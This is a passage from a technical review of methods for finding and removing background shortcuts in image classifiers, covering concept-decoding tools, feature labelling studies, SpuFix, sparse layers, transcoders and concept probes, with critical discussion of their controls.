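The comparison pictures show the animal alone. Adding firemen also adds people, takes up space, and may make the bird smaller or move it away from the centre. Pictures of a peafowl with gardeners or cyclists would be an obvious control, but Păduraru and colleagues don't report one.

They reply that artefacts of the image generator are not confusing the classifier, because it recognises generated images of the animals alone about as well as real photographs of them. The errors also move towards the class that BEE predicted, which random confusion would not produce.

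This answers part of the objection well. General clutter would almost never lead a classifier with 1,000 classes to choose "fire truck" 93.4% of the time, so the evidence for that class must come from the firemen or from something that appeared with them in the pictures.

However, the reply doesn't explain the size of the drop. If gardeners alone would have reduced peafowl recognition to 60%, much of the 94.7-point loss would come from adding people of any kind, and the firefighter association would determine which class the errors went to. Clutter could account for more of the loss in the dog cases, where many of the errors went to other classes.

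The problem is worse for the other networks, because the paper reports only how often they recognised the animal, not how often they answered "fire truck" or "American lobster". A fall in their accuracy could come from either a shared shortcut or a shared difficulty with crowded pictures.

A smaller test suggests that adding a firefighter does lower accuracy, but that the size of the drop depends on the pictures. Păduraru and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to make 20 images of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and every mistake was "fire truck". The drop was much larger with FLUX images, and 20 pictures are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. They report the same pattern in real news photographs but don't say how many they used.

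All of these tests also start from hand-picked phrases. Three successes from lists covering 1,000 classes show that BEE can find a shortcut, but they don't show what share of its phrases are shortcuts. Estimating that share would require testing a random sample of phrases, each with its own pictures and an unrelated object for comparison.

### Using the concepts to change a classifier

Păduraru and colleagues ran a training experiment that includes a control for the choice of concepts. They removed every exception from the training data, so that all waterbirds were on water and all landbirds on land. Methods that give extra weight to rare groups can't help here, because the data no longer contains any.

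Their solution adds a penalty to the training loss. For each concept b that BEE selected, with text vector t_b, the penalty is

(100²/N) × Σ_k (w_k · t_b − average over all classes of w_j · t_b)²

where N is the number of classes. It is zero when all the class directions respond equally to the concept, since the concept then can't favour one class over another. In the two-feature example, water has a product of 1.47 with one class direction and −1.47 with the other. The penalty pushes both towards their average, zero, and so towards the bird-only rule.

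The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the classifier has to label as offensive or not.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

On Waterbirds, random concepts account for 3.4 points of the 14.7-point gain. They came from the same filtered list, which contains many forest and lake concepts, so this is a demanding control. The remaining 11.3 points are good evidence that BEE's ranking identifies concepts that matter to the classifier. The CivilComments result also supports this conclusion.

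On CelebA, the gain is within the variation between training runs, even though BEE had listed "man" and "hat" for the non-blond class. Gender affects much of a face's appearance, so making the class directions respond equally to the word "man" may leave most of the gender information in place.

The concepts can also help CLIP without any training. On Waterbirds, classifying with plain sentences gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.2%. Writing several sentences for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and using the best match raised it to 50.3%. Concepts from B2T, which uses classification errors, or SpLiCE, which uses dataset statistics, gave 48.1%. The method helped only when the sentences paired each kind of bird with both kinds of background. Pairing each bird with only its usual background strengthened the shortcut and lowered worst-group accuracy to 16.7%.

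BEE also works with text-only encoders. Păduraru and colleagues applied it to notes from chest X-ray examinations in the MIMIC-CXR collection, with a classifier that decides whether a note reports an abnormality. "Chest examination" and "chest radiograph" ranked highly for the "no finding" class. The likely reason, which they found by looking at the training notes, is that notes on ill patients name the disease, while notes on healthy ones often just say that the examination showed no problems.

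They then added "chest examination" to every note. Recall, the share of a class that the classifier correctly identifies, rose by 2.1% for "no finding" and fell by 2.2% for "finding". They also wrote a sentence in which both the examination and the radiograph showed disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". The error is therefore possible, but the average effect is small. Adding an unrelated phrase of the same length would have been a useful comparison here too.

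### What the filter hides

BEE's filter is meant to remove features of the object and keep the background, but it removes anything related to any class. On ImageNet, this means one class can't appear as a shortcut for another. The UNBOX search found "husky" among the cues for dog sled, but husky is an ImageNet class, so BEE would delete the word before scoring it. It would also delete seashore, lakeside, cliff and valley, which are ImageNet classes and natural backgrounds for many of the dataset's animals.

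The filter also lets through phrases for things that look like the object but don't necessarily accompany it. The top phrases for "bald eagle" include "osprey" and "row of american flags". Mistaking an osprey for a bald eagle is an ordinary error between similar birds, so the flags are a much better candidate for a spurious correlation. "Kettle" ranks high for "coffeemaker", and "crochet squares" for "crossword", presumably because both have a grid. To find the shortcuts, a person still has to go through the list and separate what accompanies the object from what looks like it.

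Păduraru and colleagues say that they did not see the filter remove too much, because BEE kept finding new and meaningful shortcuts. But the filter could still have removed others. They also say that letting class-related concepts through was not a problem at scale, because adding the listed concepts to images reduced accuracy. But they tested only a few concepts, and adding an osprey to an image might reduce accuracy too.

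They accept two other gaps. Details that the captioning model leaves out never become candidates. CLIP's representation may lose low-level cues, such as patterns in individual pixels, that another classifier could use.

### Does the shortcut come from the dataset or from CLIP?

BEE starts the class direction at the text vector for "fire truck", and its score uses the final direction, so a phrase can rank highly because of where the direction started. "Firefighter", for example, was probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's space before anyone trained a classifier on ImageNet.

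bit-ml's introduction presents the change during training as the sign of a shortcut. Scoring that change directly would be simple:

(final w_k − starting w_k) · t_c

This would remove the initial similarity. Another control would be to run CLIP on the peafowl pictures before the ImageNet training, using the class names as directions. If it also classified them as "fire truck", ImageNet would not be the main cause.

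Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two sources is an open problem, and say that BEE is meant only to find what the trained classifier relies on. They think the dataset matters more because BEE recovered the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, and because the ImageNet concepts also hurt the performance of networks that had no connection to CLIP.

The Waterbirds evidence is fairly convincing, because the dataset's creators chose how to pair birds with backgrounds. The evidence from other networks is less convincing, partly because it lacks a control. Also, six networks in the appendix share the basic design of BEE's classifier, a linear layer trained on ImageNet on top of a frozen encoder, though their encoders learned from photographs with hashtags. These networks recognised between 78.3% and 99.7% of the peafowl beside firemen, while the classifier built on CLIP recognised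 5.3%.

The comparison is a little biased against CLIP because the firemen came from a list made with CLIP, and training details also differ. Still, the labelled images were the same, so ImageNet can't be the whole explanation. ImageNet may well supply the pairing of firefighters and trucks, while the encoder strongly affects how much the classifier depends on it. The CLIP classifier has the shortcut either way, but if the association comes mainly from the encoder, adding photographs of firefighters without trucks might do little to fix it.

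### Splitting CLIP's own score into concepts

When CLIP classifies with sentences, the text encoder supplies the class directions, so its associations are part of the classifier. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, split the score of such a classifier into contributions from named concepts. Their method, EZPC, uses 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, which GPT-3 had generated from the class names. Each concept j gets a vector a_j, and for an image vector v and a class direction t the score is

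Σ_j (v · a_j)(t · a_j)

A concept contributes a lot when both the image and the class respond to it. Each concept's vector a_j starts as its text vector, but the classifier was almost always wrong when these vectors were left unchanged. Training therefore adjusts them so that the classifier reproduces CLIP's predictions, while a second loss keeps each vector close to its starting point.

The resulting classifier copies CLIP reasonably well. The two chose the same class for 92.9% of images on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and for 72.4% on all 1,000 classes. Because they disagree on more than a quarter of images on full ImageNet, the explanations there are often for an answer CLIP didn't give.

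The names also call for caution because matching CLIP's predictions can't determine which vector a_j stands for "feathers" and which for "metal". If the vectors are the columns of a matrix A, the score is v A Aᵀ t, which equals CLIP's own score v · t whenever A Aᵀ is the identity matrix. Mixing the columns with any rotation R leaves the score unchanged, because (AR)(AR)ᵀ = A Aᵀ. Only the second loss ties the columns to their names.

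The learned vectors seem only loosely tied to the concepts they are named after. On the 100-class version, the average cosine similarity between a learned vector and the text vector of its own concept was 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors keep their meaning, but the text vectors of two different concepts in the list had an average similarity of 0.69, so 0.65 is not high in this space. Searching for the images that respond most to a concept gives better evidence, since a search for "large wings" returned birds. A systematic test would check whether each learned vector is closer to the text vector of its own concept than to those of the other concepts.

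Ozdemir and colleagues also tested whether the top concepts affect predictions. Removing the ten largest contributions to the predicted class changed the prediction for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. Arithmetic explains most of this gap, because subtracting the largest terms of a sum lowers it more than subtracting random ones. The test also changes only EZPC's score, not CLIP. The 83.1% of predictions that stayed the same may be more useful, because this figure suggests that a list of ten concepts leaves out much of what supports the answer.

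Some of the listed concepts aren't in the picture. For a photograph of the sea, the top ten included "a hammock" and a paddleboard, which Ozdemir and colleagues attribute to associations with the class. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, 2026) describes a related problem, "concept hallucination", in which CLIP wrongly predicts that a concept is present or absent. An explanation that lists a hammock therefore doesn't show that CLIP relied on a hammock in the image.

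### Naming the parts of CLIP's encoder

A class direction can use the background only if the encoder supplies it. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, look for concepts in the encoder's weights, without using any images. They study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between patches of an image. One matrix W in each head determines what information it moves, and singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple pieces:

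W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece of an attention head detects one direction, u, in its input and writes another, v, to its output, with strength σ. The last four layers of the CLIP model studied have 16 heads each, and each head has 64 pieces, for a total of 4,096.

Gentile and colleagues move each output direction into the shared image–text space and write it as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights, much as Zhou and colleagues did with class directions. Taking the nearest phrases gave sets of near-synonyms that missed part of the meaning, while the most accurate sums mixed unrelated phrases, so they give a bonus to phrases that resemble those already in the sum. The phrases for one direction were "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california", which describe a scene that could help a classifier recognize a seabird.

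To test the names, they removed pieces whose phrases described backgrounds, by setting σ to zero, and classified Waterbirds with sentences.

| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove random pieces | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads linked to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove pieces linked to backgrounds | 82.7% | 70.6% |

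This is stronger evidence than EZPC's removal test, because it changes CLIP itself and measures accuracy on real labels. Removing the same number of random pieces made the classifier slightly worse, so the improvement depends on which pieces are removed. Removing pieces instead of whole heads adds only 2.6 points to worst-group accuracy.

The researchers also knew in advance that backgrounds were the problem. They used a language model to judge which phrases were relevant to the task, which is easy when the task is to recognise birds and the phrases describe beaches. If an ImageNet class had an unknown shortcut, the names alone would not show which of the 4,096 pieces the class's score depends on.

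## Which internal features add up to a class score, and which of them are scenery?

A class score is a sum, so a person can inspect its largest terms without having to put the whole class direction into words. Written out entry by entry, the score of class k for an image x is

score of class k = w_k1 h_1(x) + w_k2 h_2(x) + ... + c_k

Each entry h_j(x) of the representation is the activation of one internal feature, and w_kj is that feature's weight for class k. Their product is the feature's contribution to the class score. Activations just before the last layer of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so a feature with a positive weight can raise the score but never lower it. To find out what a feature detects, people look at the photographs that activate it most.

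Suppose the score for "hummingbird" depends on three features: the bird's body, a feeder and a blurred green background. Every hummingbird photograph in the training set shows the bird and the green background, and 15% also show a feeder. With invented weights, and leaving out the constant c_k, the contributions are:

| Feature | Weight | Activation when present | Bird at a feeder | Feeder, no bird | Average over hummingbird photographs |
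|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Feeder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Green background | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 11.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 |

The empty feeder scores 7.5, while a hummingbird with no feeder scores 5.5. If some other class scored 6 on both pictures, the classifier would label the empty feeder a hummingbird and miss the real one.

The feeder has the largest weight but the smallest average contribution, because most photographs don't contain one. Someone who ranks the features by average contribution could therefore miss it. The green background contributes more on average but, like "close-up" in the fire truck example, it may not favour one bird class over another.

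### Having people sort the features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked features by their average contribution to each class score. For each class, they averaged each feature's activation over the training images that a ResNet-50 assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the feature's weight for the class. They kept the five features with the highest products. The network was trained adversarially, on images slightly altered to fool it. This lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs but makes single features easier for people to recognise.

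Five workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five images that most activated the feature, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies altered to activate it more. If most of the workers chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi called the feature "spurious", which here means a scene feature. Otherwise, they called it "core".

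Of 1,160 features across 232 classes, 160 were scene features, and 93 classes had at least one. A scene feature is better evidence of a shortcut than a decoded word like "freeway", because each feature contributed heavily to the class score in at least one network. The method can still miss some features, because a heatmap can't isolate a property such as gender, which has no single location in the picture, and a feature like the feeder in the example could easily fall outside the top five.

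In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found that the feature was scenery in 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, spread over 357 classes. The labels must apply to pairs because the same feature can be an object feature for one class and a scene feature for another. For example, a feature that responded to flowers was an object feature for "daisy" and a scene feature for "monarch butterfly".

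Of the scene features, 63.8% were also object features for some other class. This is a problem for BEE's filter, which deletes every phrase related to any class. But the figure may be somewhat inflated. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, so one feature can respond to quite different things in different classes.

Wang and colleagues then sorted each class's validation images by how strongly they activated its scene features, and compared the ten highest with the ten lowest. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the lowest ten, by 10 to 30%. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models, and models tended to agree on which classes had large gaps (the average correlation was 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters far more than the training method. That seems plausible,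 but some of the gap may arise because the lowest ten images are harder for other reasons. For example, an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden by grass.

In 15.7% of the classes, models were less accurate on images with strong scene features than on those with weak ones. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower. The scene feature in that class was the body of the car, which is also the object of several other classes. Many such photographs contain two objects from ImageNet's list, so a prediction counted as wrong may be a reasonable answer to a badly labelled picture.

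The rankings can also be used to repair the classifier with little retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using the 100 training images from each affected class that had the weakest scene features. This brought the gap below 5% and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3%. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

### What the largest terms leave out

An explanation based on five of 2,048 features may omit most of what determines the score. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured this by restricting an ImageNet classifier to the ten features with the largest weights for each class. They also tested the classifier with only those ten removed.

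| ResNet-50 and last layer | All features | Ten largest only | All but the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Standard training, sparse layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary layer | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Adversarial training, sparse layer | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

With adversarial training and an ordinary last layer, the ten features with the largest weights did worse than the other 2,038. Singla and Feizi ranked features by average contribution instead of weight, so this result doesn't apply exactly to their top five. But it suggests that a class with no scene features in its top five could still have several lower in the ranking.

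The sparse layers in the table are Wong and colleagues' solution. They kept the encoder and fitted a new last layer, adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ × [α Σ|w| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ w²]

Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier.

The sparse layer made the classifier easier to understand. Wong and colleagues showed workers five features that the classifier used for an unnamed class and asked which of three images would get the highest probability for that class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33.3%. The result for the ordinary layer suggests caution about any method that explains such a layer with a handful of its features.

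Workers also described what the images that activated a feature had in common. They named a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel", and marked both as part of the surroundings. When Wong and colleagues edited these patterns into pictures of other things, the sparse classifier's prediction changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". UNBOX later also found the link between water and snorkels.

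The original classifier changed its answer in only some of these cases. A sparse layer is a new classifier, and it may depend on the fence more than the original does, because with only 20 features it has less other evidence to outweigh the fence.

### Hummingbirds and their feeders

Neuhaus and colleagues kept the original last layer and grouped its contributions instead. For class k, they list an image's contributions as a vector, ψ(x) = (w_k1 h_1(x), w_k2 h_2(x), ...). Principal component analysis then finds the directions v_1, v_2, ... along which these lists vary most among the class's training images, with each direction perpendicular to the others. Writing m for the average list, the score becomes

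score of class k = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + ... + (sum of the entries of m) + c_k

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − m))

In the three-feature example, a photograph of a bird at a feeder has the list (4, 6, 1.5), and the average list is (4, 0.9, 1.5). Only the feeder varies, so the first component is (0, 1, 0), and its α for this photograph is 6 − 0.9 = 5.1. Adding the average total of 6.4 gives the score of 11.5. The feeder ranks last by average contribution but first by variation, because it is strong in a minority of the photographs. A component can also combine several features, which helps if one feature responds to the feeder's red plastic and another to its glass.

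The real hummingbird class is similar. Its second component responds to feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the class's training images and partly visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the network that Singla and Feizi had used and found that none of its top five single features for "hummingbird" picked out the feeder.

To find scene features across ImageNet, they started from a plain grey image for each component and changed the pixels, within a limit, to raise α. They again used an adversarially trained network, because the same procedure on an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. From the 128 components with the most variation in each class, they kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. If such a picture shows a feeder but no bird, the feeder is probably enough to make the network predict the class.

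One researcher looked at the generated picture, the five training images with the highest α, and their heatmaps, and marked a component only if all three pointed to something outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the marked components, and they kept 322 from 233 classes. The count is lower than Wang and colleagues' 630, mostly because the standard is stricter.

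Neuhaus and colleagues use the term "spurious class extension" for cases where an accompanying feature triggers a class on its own. For example, classifiers label an empty feeder "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish this from a feature that two classes share but that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". Unlike a class extension, this error can easily show up on an ordinary test set, because the test set contains fountains.

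Real photographs confirmed the extensions. The Spurious ImageNet dataset has 75 images for each of 100 scene features, all taken from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million pictures. Each image has a high α but contains no object from the class. A classifier's score for a class is how often it gives a higher class probability to a real example than to an image of scenery alone, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance.

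The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, and ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network, averaged 0.803. The same ConvNeXt-L reached 0.910 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. Having separate classes for scenery apparently helps, but it doesn't solve the problem.

The scores are low partly because the dataset includes only images that at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified, so the scores don't measure how often classifiers mistake a randomly chosen feeder for a hummingbird. They do show that networks with different designs make the same mistake on real, unedited photographs.

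Each α is a term in the class score, so scenery can be removed by subtracting it. The researchers' method, SpuFix, subtracts α whenever it is positive for a component they marked. This raised the adversarially trained network from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. To use SpuFix on another network, they look for the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with α. The gains were smaller there, with ConvNeXt-L rising from 0.803 to 0.819, possibly because the other network spreads the feeder over several directions and SpuFix removes only one.

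### Using mistakes to find the scenery

People have to do all of this labelling, even if it takes them only 13 hours. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) try to automate it using a classifier's mistakes. Their method needs images with class labels but no labels for backgrounds or other attributes.

They first cut the images that the classifier assigned to a class into patches and collect the patches' activations in a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates A as a product:

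A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a part, such as "open water", and each row of U records how much of each part a patch contains. Neither matrix may have negative entries, so parts can add up but can't cancel each other out. This tends to produce parts that people can recognise.

Next, they take each image that the classifier got wrong and change its representation a in the direction that most reduces the error. With two classes and a linear last layer, this corrective step works out as

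a′ = a + d(1 − p)(w_true − w_other)

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class and d is the step size. The representation moves along the difference between the two class directions. Vitry and colleagues set negative entries of a′ to zero and split it into parts again, to see which parts have appeared or disappeared.

The reasoning is that a missed waterbird usually still looks like a bird but lacks water, so the correction adds water. A false alarm is often a landbird in front of water, so the correction removes the water. A part's score is the average of two numbers: the share of missed examples that gain the part minus the share that lose it, and the share of false alarms that lose the part minus the share that gain it. If water is present in 10% of missed waterbirds before the step and 80% after it, and in 90% of false alarms before and 30% after, its score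 is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag any part that scores above 0.55.

The method uses a step size of 20,000 because the score became more reliable as the step grew and then levelled off. With a step this large, the class directions probably outweigh the image's own content. The method may therefore be close to decoding the class direction itself, with the mistakes showing which parts of that direction were missing before the step.

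To test the flagged parts, they removed them from every image's representation without retraining anything. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Change to the classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Remove random parts | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Remove flagged parts | 63.8% | 53.8% |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the flagged parts matter, since removing the same number of random parts didn't help. But Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold after comparing scores with the known backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't fully test whether the method can find an unknown shortcut. The CelebA experiment is a fairer test because they reused the Waterbirds settings. Its 10.4-point gain is harder to interpret, because the results of random removal varied widely between runs.

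The flagged parts on CelebA also match gender poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they averaged 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other parts, and none exceeded 0.4. On Waterbirds, the flagged parts' match with the background averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other parts. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread across the face, while a patch can capture only local hints of it, such as long hair or eye make-up.

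Some of the flagged parts may show the object itself. One part flagged for "not blond" shows only dark hair, which defines the class. The method assumes that missed examples still contain the object features, but those features may be hidden or faint. If a waterbird's feet are under water, the image doesn't show webbed feet, and a correction that adds them would make them look like scenery.

Removal failed on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color usually matches the digit. Worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the parts. Random removal lowered it even more. Vitry and colleagues think their parts mix color with shape, so removing one also removes some of the other. Even on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after removal was well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached by retraining a larger network with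 background labels.

### Sparse features and the links between them

A sparse autoencoder is another way to get separate features. It approximates a representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ..., where training keeps most of the activations z at zero. Feature i then contributes z_i (w_k · d_i) to the score for class k, so people can still inspect the class score as a sum.

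In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, and Sharma measured how suppressing selected features changed the class scores. However, some features had several meanings, and the activation maps were coarse. Both problems make it harder to sort features into object and scenery. If a feature responds to both tail fins and runways, for example, neither label fits.

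Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which earlier researchers developed for language models. Between its attention steps, a vision transformer applies small networks to each patch separately, and a transcoder learns to imitate these networks using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The link from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

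link(s, t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes to the layers in between) · (the vector that t reads)

This number depends only on the trained weights, so it can be computed without images. Some strong links connect features that are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues regard these links as interference and correct for it by multiplying each link's strength by how often its two features are active in the same image.

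The corrected links identify features that affect accuracy. For 50 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly linked features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features did not lower it. The drop was smaller for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels (70% to 44%) and smallest for one trained with Dino (76% to 62%).

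To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues pick a late feature that strongly affects a class score and look for earlier features that are strongly linked to it but rarely occur with it in images of the class. They show results for two classes, finding graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", and both match Neuhaus and colleagues' findings. They describe the search as automatic, but a person still has to look at the images that activate a feature to know that it represents graffiti.

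Two examples with known answers are weak evidence that a detector works, and the rule itself has problems. Water accompanies 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, so on those images it would have a strong link and occur often, and Chen and colleagues' scheme would label it a "causal" concept. The rule suits feeders because they appear in a minority of hummingbird photographs, but it would miss the scenery that appears most consistently unless the images used for counting had more varied backgrounds. It could also flag an uncommon object feature, such as plumage that only some of the birds have. Interference also produces strong links between features that rarely occur together, which is the same pattern the rule looks for.

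Chen and colleagues also remove background features from a CLIP classifier trained on Waterbirds, using a separate procedure that starts from images sorted by background. They list the features that influence predictions on water images and do the same for land images. They assume that features on both lists describe birds, and replace the rest with their average values.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
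|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| SpLiCE, which removes chosen words from CLIP's representation | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |

The 23-point gain for waterbirds on land is large, and the random control makes it unlikely that removing arbitrary active features would have worked. The autoencoder used the same selection procedure and a dictionary of the same size, so the transcoder seems to be the better tool here. However, the table covers only birds on land. If the change also made the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird" in general, its accuracy would fall on landbirds on water, a group that Chen and colleagues don't report.

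### Choosing the names first

These methods find features that a person then has to name. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) start with the names instead, using a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition. A language model proposes 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To see where each phrase applies in an image, they draw a small red circle at each position on a grid and use CLIP to measure how well the marked image matches the phrase.

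The similarities form a matrix S, with one row for each position and one column for each phrase. Akash and colleagues put S in the place of U in the factorisation and learn only W:

A ≈ S Wᵀ

Each column of W therefore has a name from the start. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and calculates how much of each named part the classifier's activations contain. Unlike Wong and colleagues' sparse layers, it doesn't change the classifier.

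Akash and colleagues tested the parts on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34, by removing the most important ones and measuring how much the prediction deteriorated. The method scored 0.902 (higher is better). FACE, a factorisation method whose parts have no names, scored 0.939, so naming the parts lowers the score slightly. When they learned U in the usual way and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find parts that affect the classifier's predictions.

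The comparison shows that fixing S helps, but not that the names are correct. A stronger control would be to fit the same model with 25 phrases from an unrelated class. If "metal strings" and "stage lighting" explained a cat classifier nearly as well as "pointy ears", a good fit would be little evidence that the names are correct.

The lists are useful for finding shortcuts because they include scenery. The parts for "basketball" include "crowd in the background", and those for "ambulance" include "paramedics nearby" and "urban street setting". The method doesn't separate these from object parts such as "front grille", but sorting short phrases is much easier than interpreting numbered features. A language model could probably do most of the sorting, just as Gentile and colleagues used one to pick out phrases about beaches.

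As with Kim and colleagues' hand-picked concepts, the method can find only what is on the list. The language model's list contains things that usually go with an ambulance, and it may omit features that appear in the photographs only because of how someone collected them.

Names can also be attached to the wrong part of an image. On a vision transformer, removing the named parts barely affected the predictions, with a score of 0.02. Akash and colleagues explain that this network predicts from a separate summary vector, which the removal did not change. But the maps were also poor. For a crocodile, the phrase "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around the animal, so someone who read only the phrase would count it as an object feature by mistake.

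## How can the object be told apart from the scene it usually appears in?

If every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, a classifier could score perfectly on those photographs by detecting the animal, the water or any mixture of the two, and its answers wouldn't show which it had learned. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions. In theory, a couple of examples that show one concept without the other are enough to separate them.

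Reading the classifier's weights doesn't get around this problem. Someone still has to say which direction in the representation stands for the crocodile, and that direction usually comes from photographs with the same water in them. In the waterbird example, with o for the bird and b for the background, suppose a researcher tests whether a classifier uses the bird's body by fitting a probe that separates photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds. The probe learns the best rule for those photographs, 2o + 2.94b, so the researcher's concept direction for "waterbird body" is (2, 2.94). A classifier that uses only the background has class direction (0, 1), and the dot product of the two directions is 2.94. Because this is positive, Kim and colleagues' test would report that the bird's body raises the classifier's score, even though the classifier uses only the background.

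### Probes trained without the object

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can detect an object without being trained on it. They took activations from the first block of the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their images came from Broden, a collection in which people have outlined objects. They kept the 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area. For each kind, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then tested it on 100 of each, so guessing would score 50%.

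They then built a second probe from the ordinary probe's mistakes. For horses, they ran the ordinary probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly marked as containing one. They trained the second probe to separate these false alarms from the original 50 images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. Averaged over the 148 objects, probes trained on false alarms detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

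The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Among the pairs of different objects that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list, "countertop" and "toilet" were the most similar, at 0.535.

The accuracy figures show convincingly that a probe can pass the usual quality check without detecting anything specific to its object, and many papers use that check to argue that a concept direction is sound. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because the procedure would produce some similarity anyway. The false alarms score highly along the first direction, so a new probe that separates them from ordinary images will partly recover that direction, even if it was mostly noise. Both probes also use the same 50 images as negative examples. Repeating the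 procedure with a random starting direction would show how much of the 0.62 comes from selecting images by their score.

A linear probe can learn an object's usual scene along with the object. The representation has far more entries than there are training images, and for every one of the 148 objects, a probe could separate the training images perfectly. Many different directions do this, and there is little in the images to favor the one that represents the object alone. If an object appears in its usual scene 95% of the time, only two or three of 50 images show it elsewhere.

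### Were the false alarms scenes or look-alikes?

In the published examples, false alarms for "building" tend to show sky and those for "car" show roads and buildings, while those for "dog" show other animals.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count all of these as spurious, because they define a spurious feature as one that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. This definition covers two different faults. A probe can learn the scene, such as the road around a car, or it can learn object features that are too general, such as the fur and four legs that make a dog probe respond to a sheep. BEE's lists for "bald eagle" also mixed the two, with both American flags and ospreys. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't report what share of the false alarms were scenes, so the 74% accuracy can't be attributed to scenes alone.

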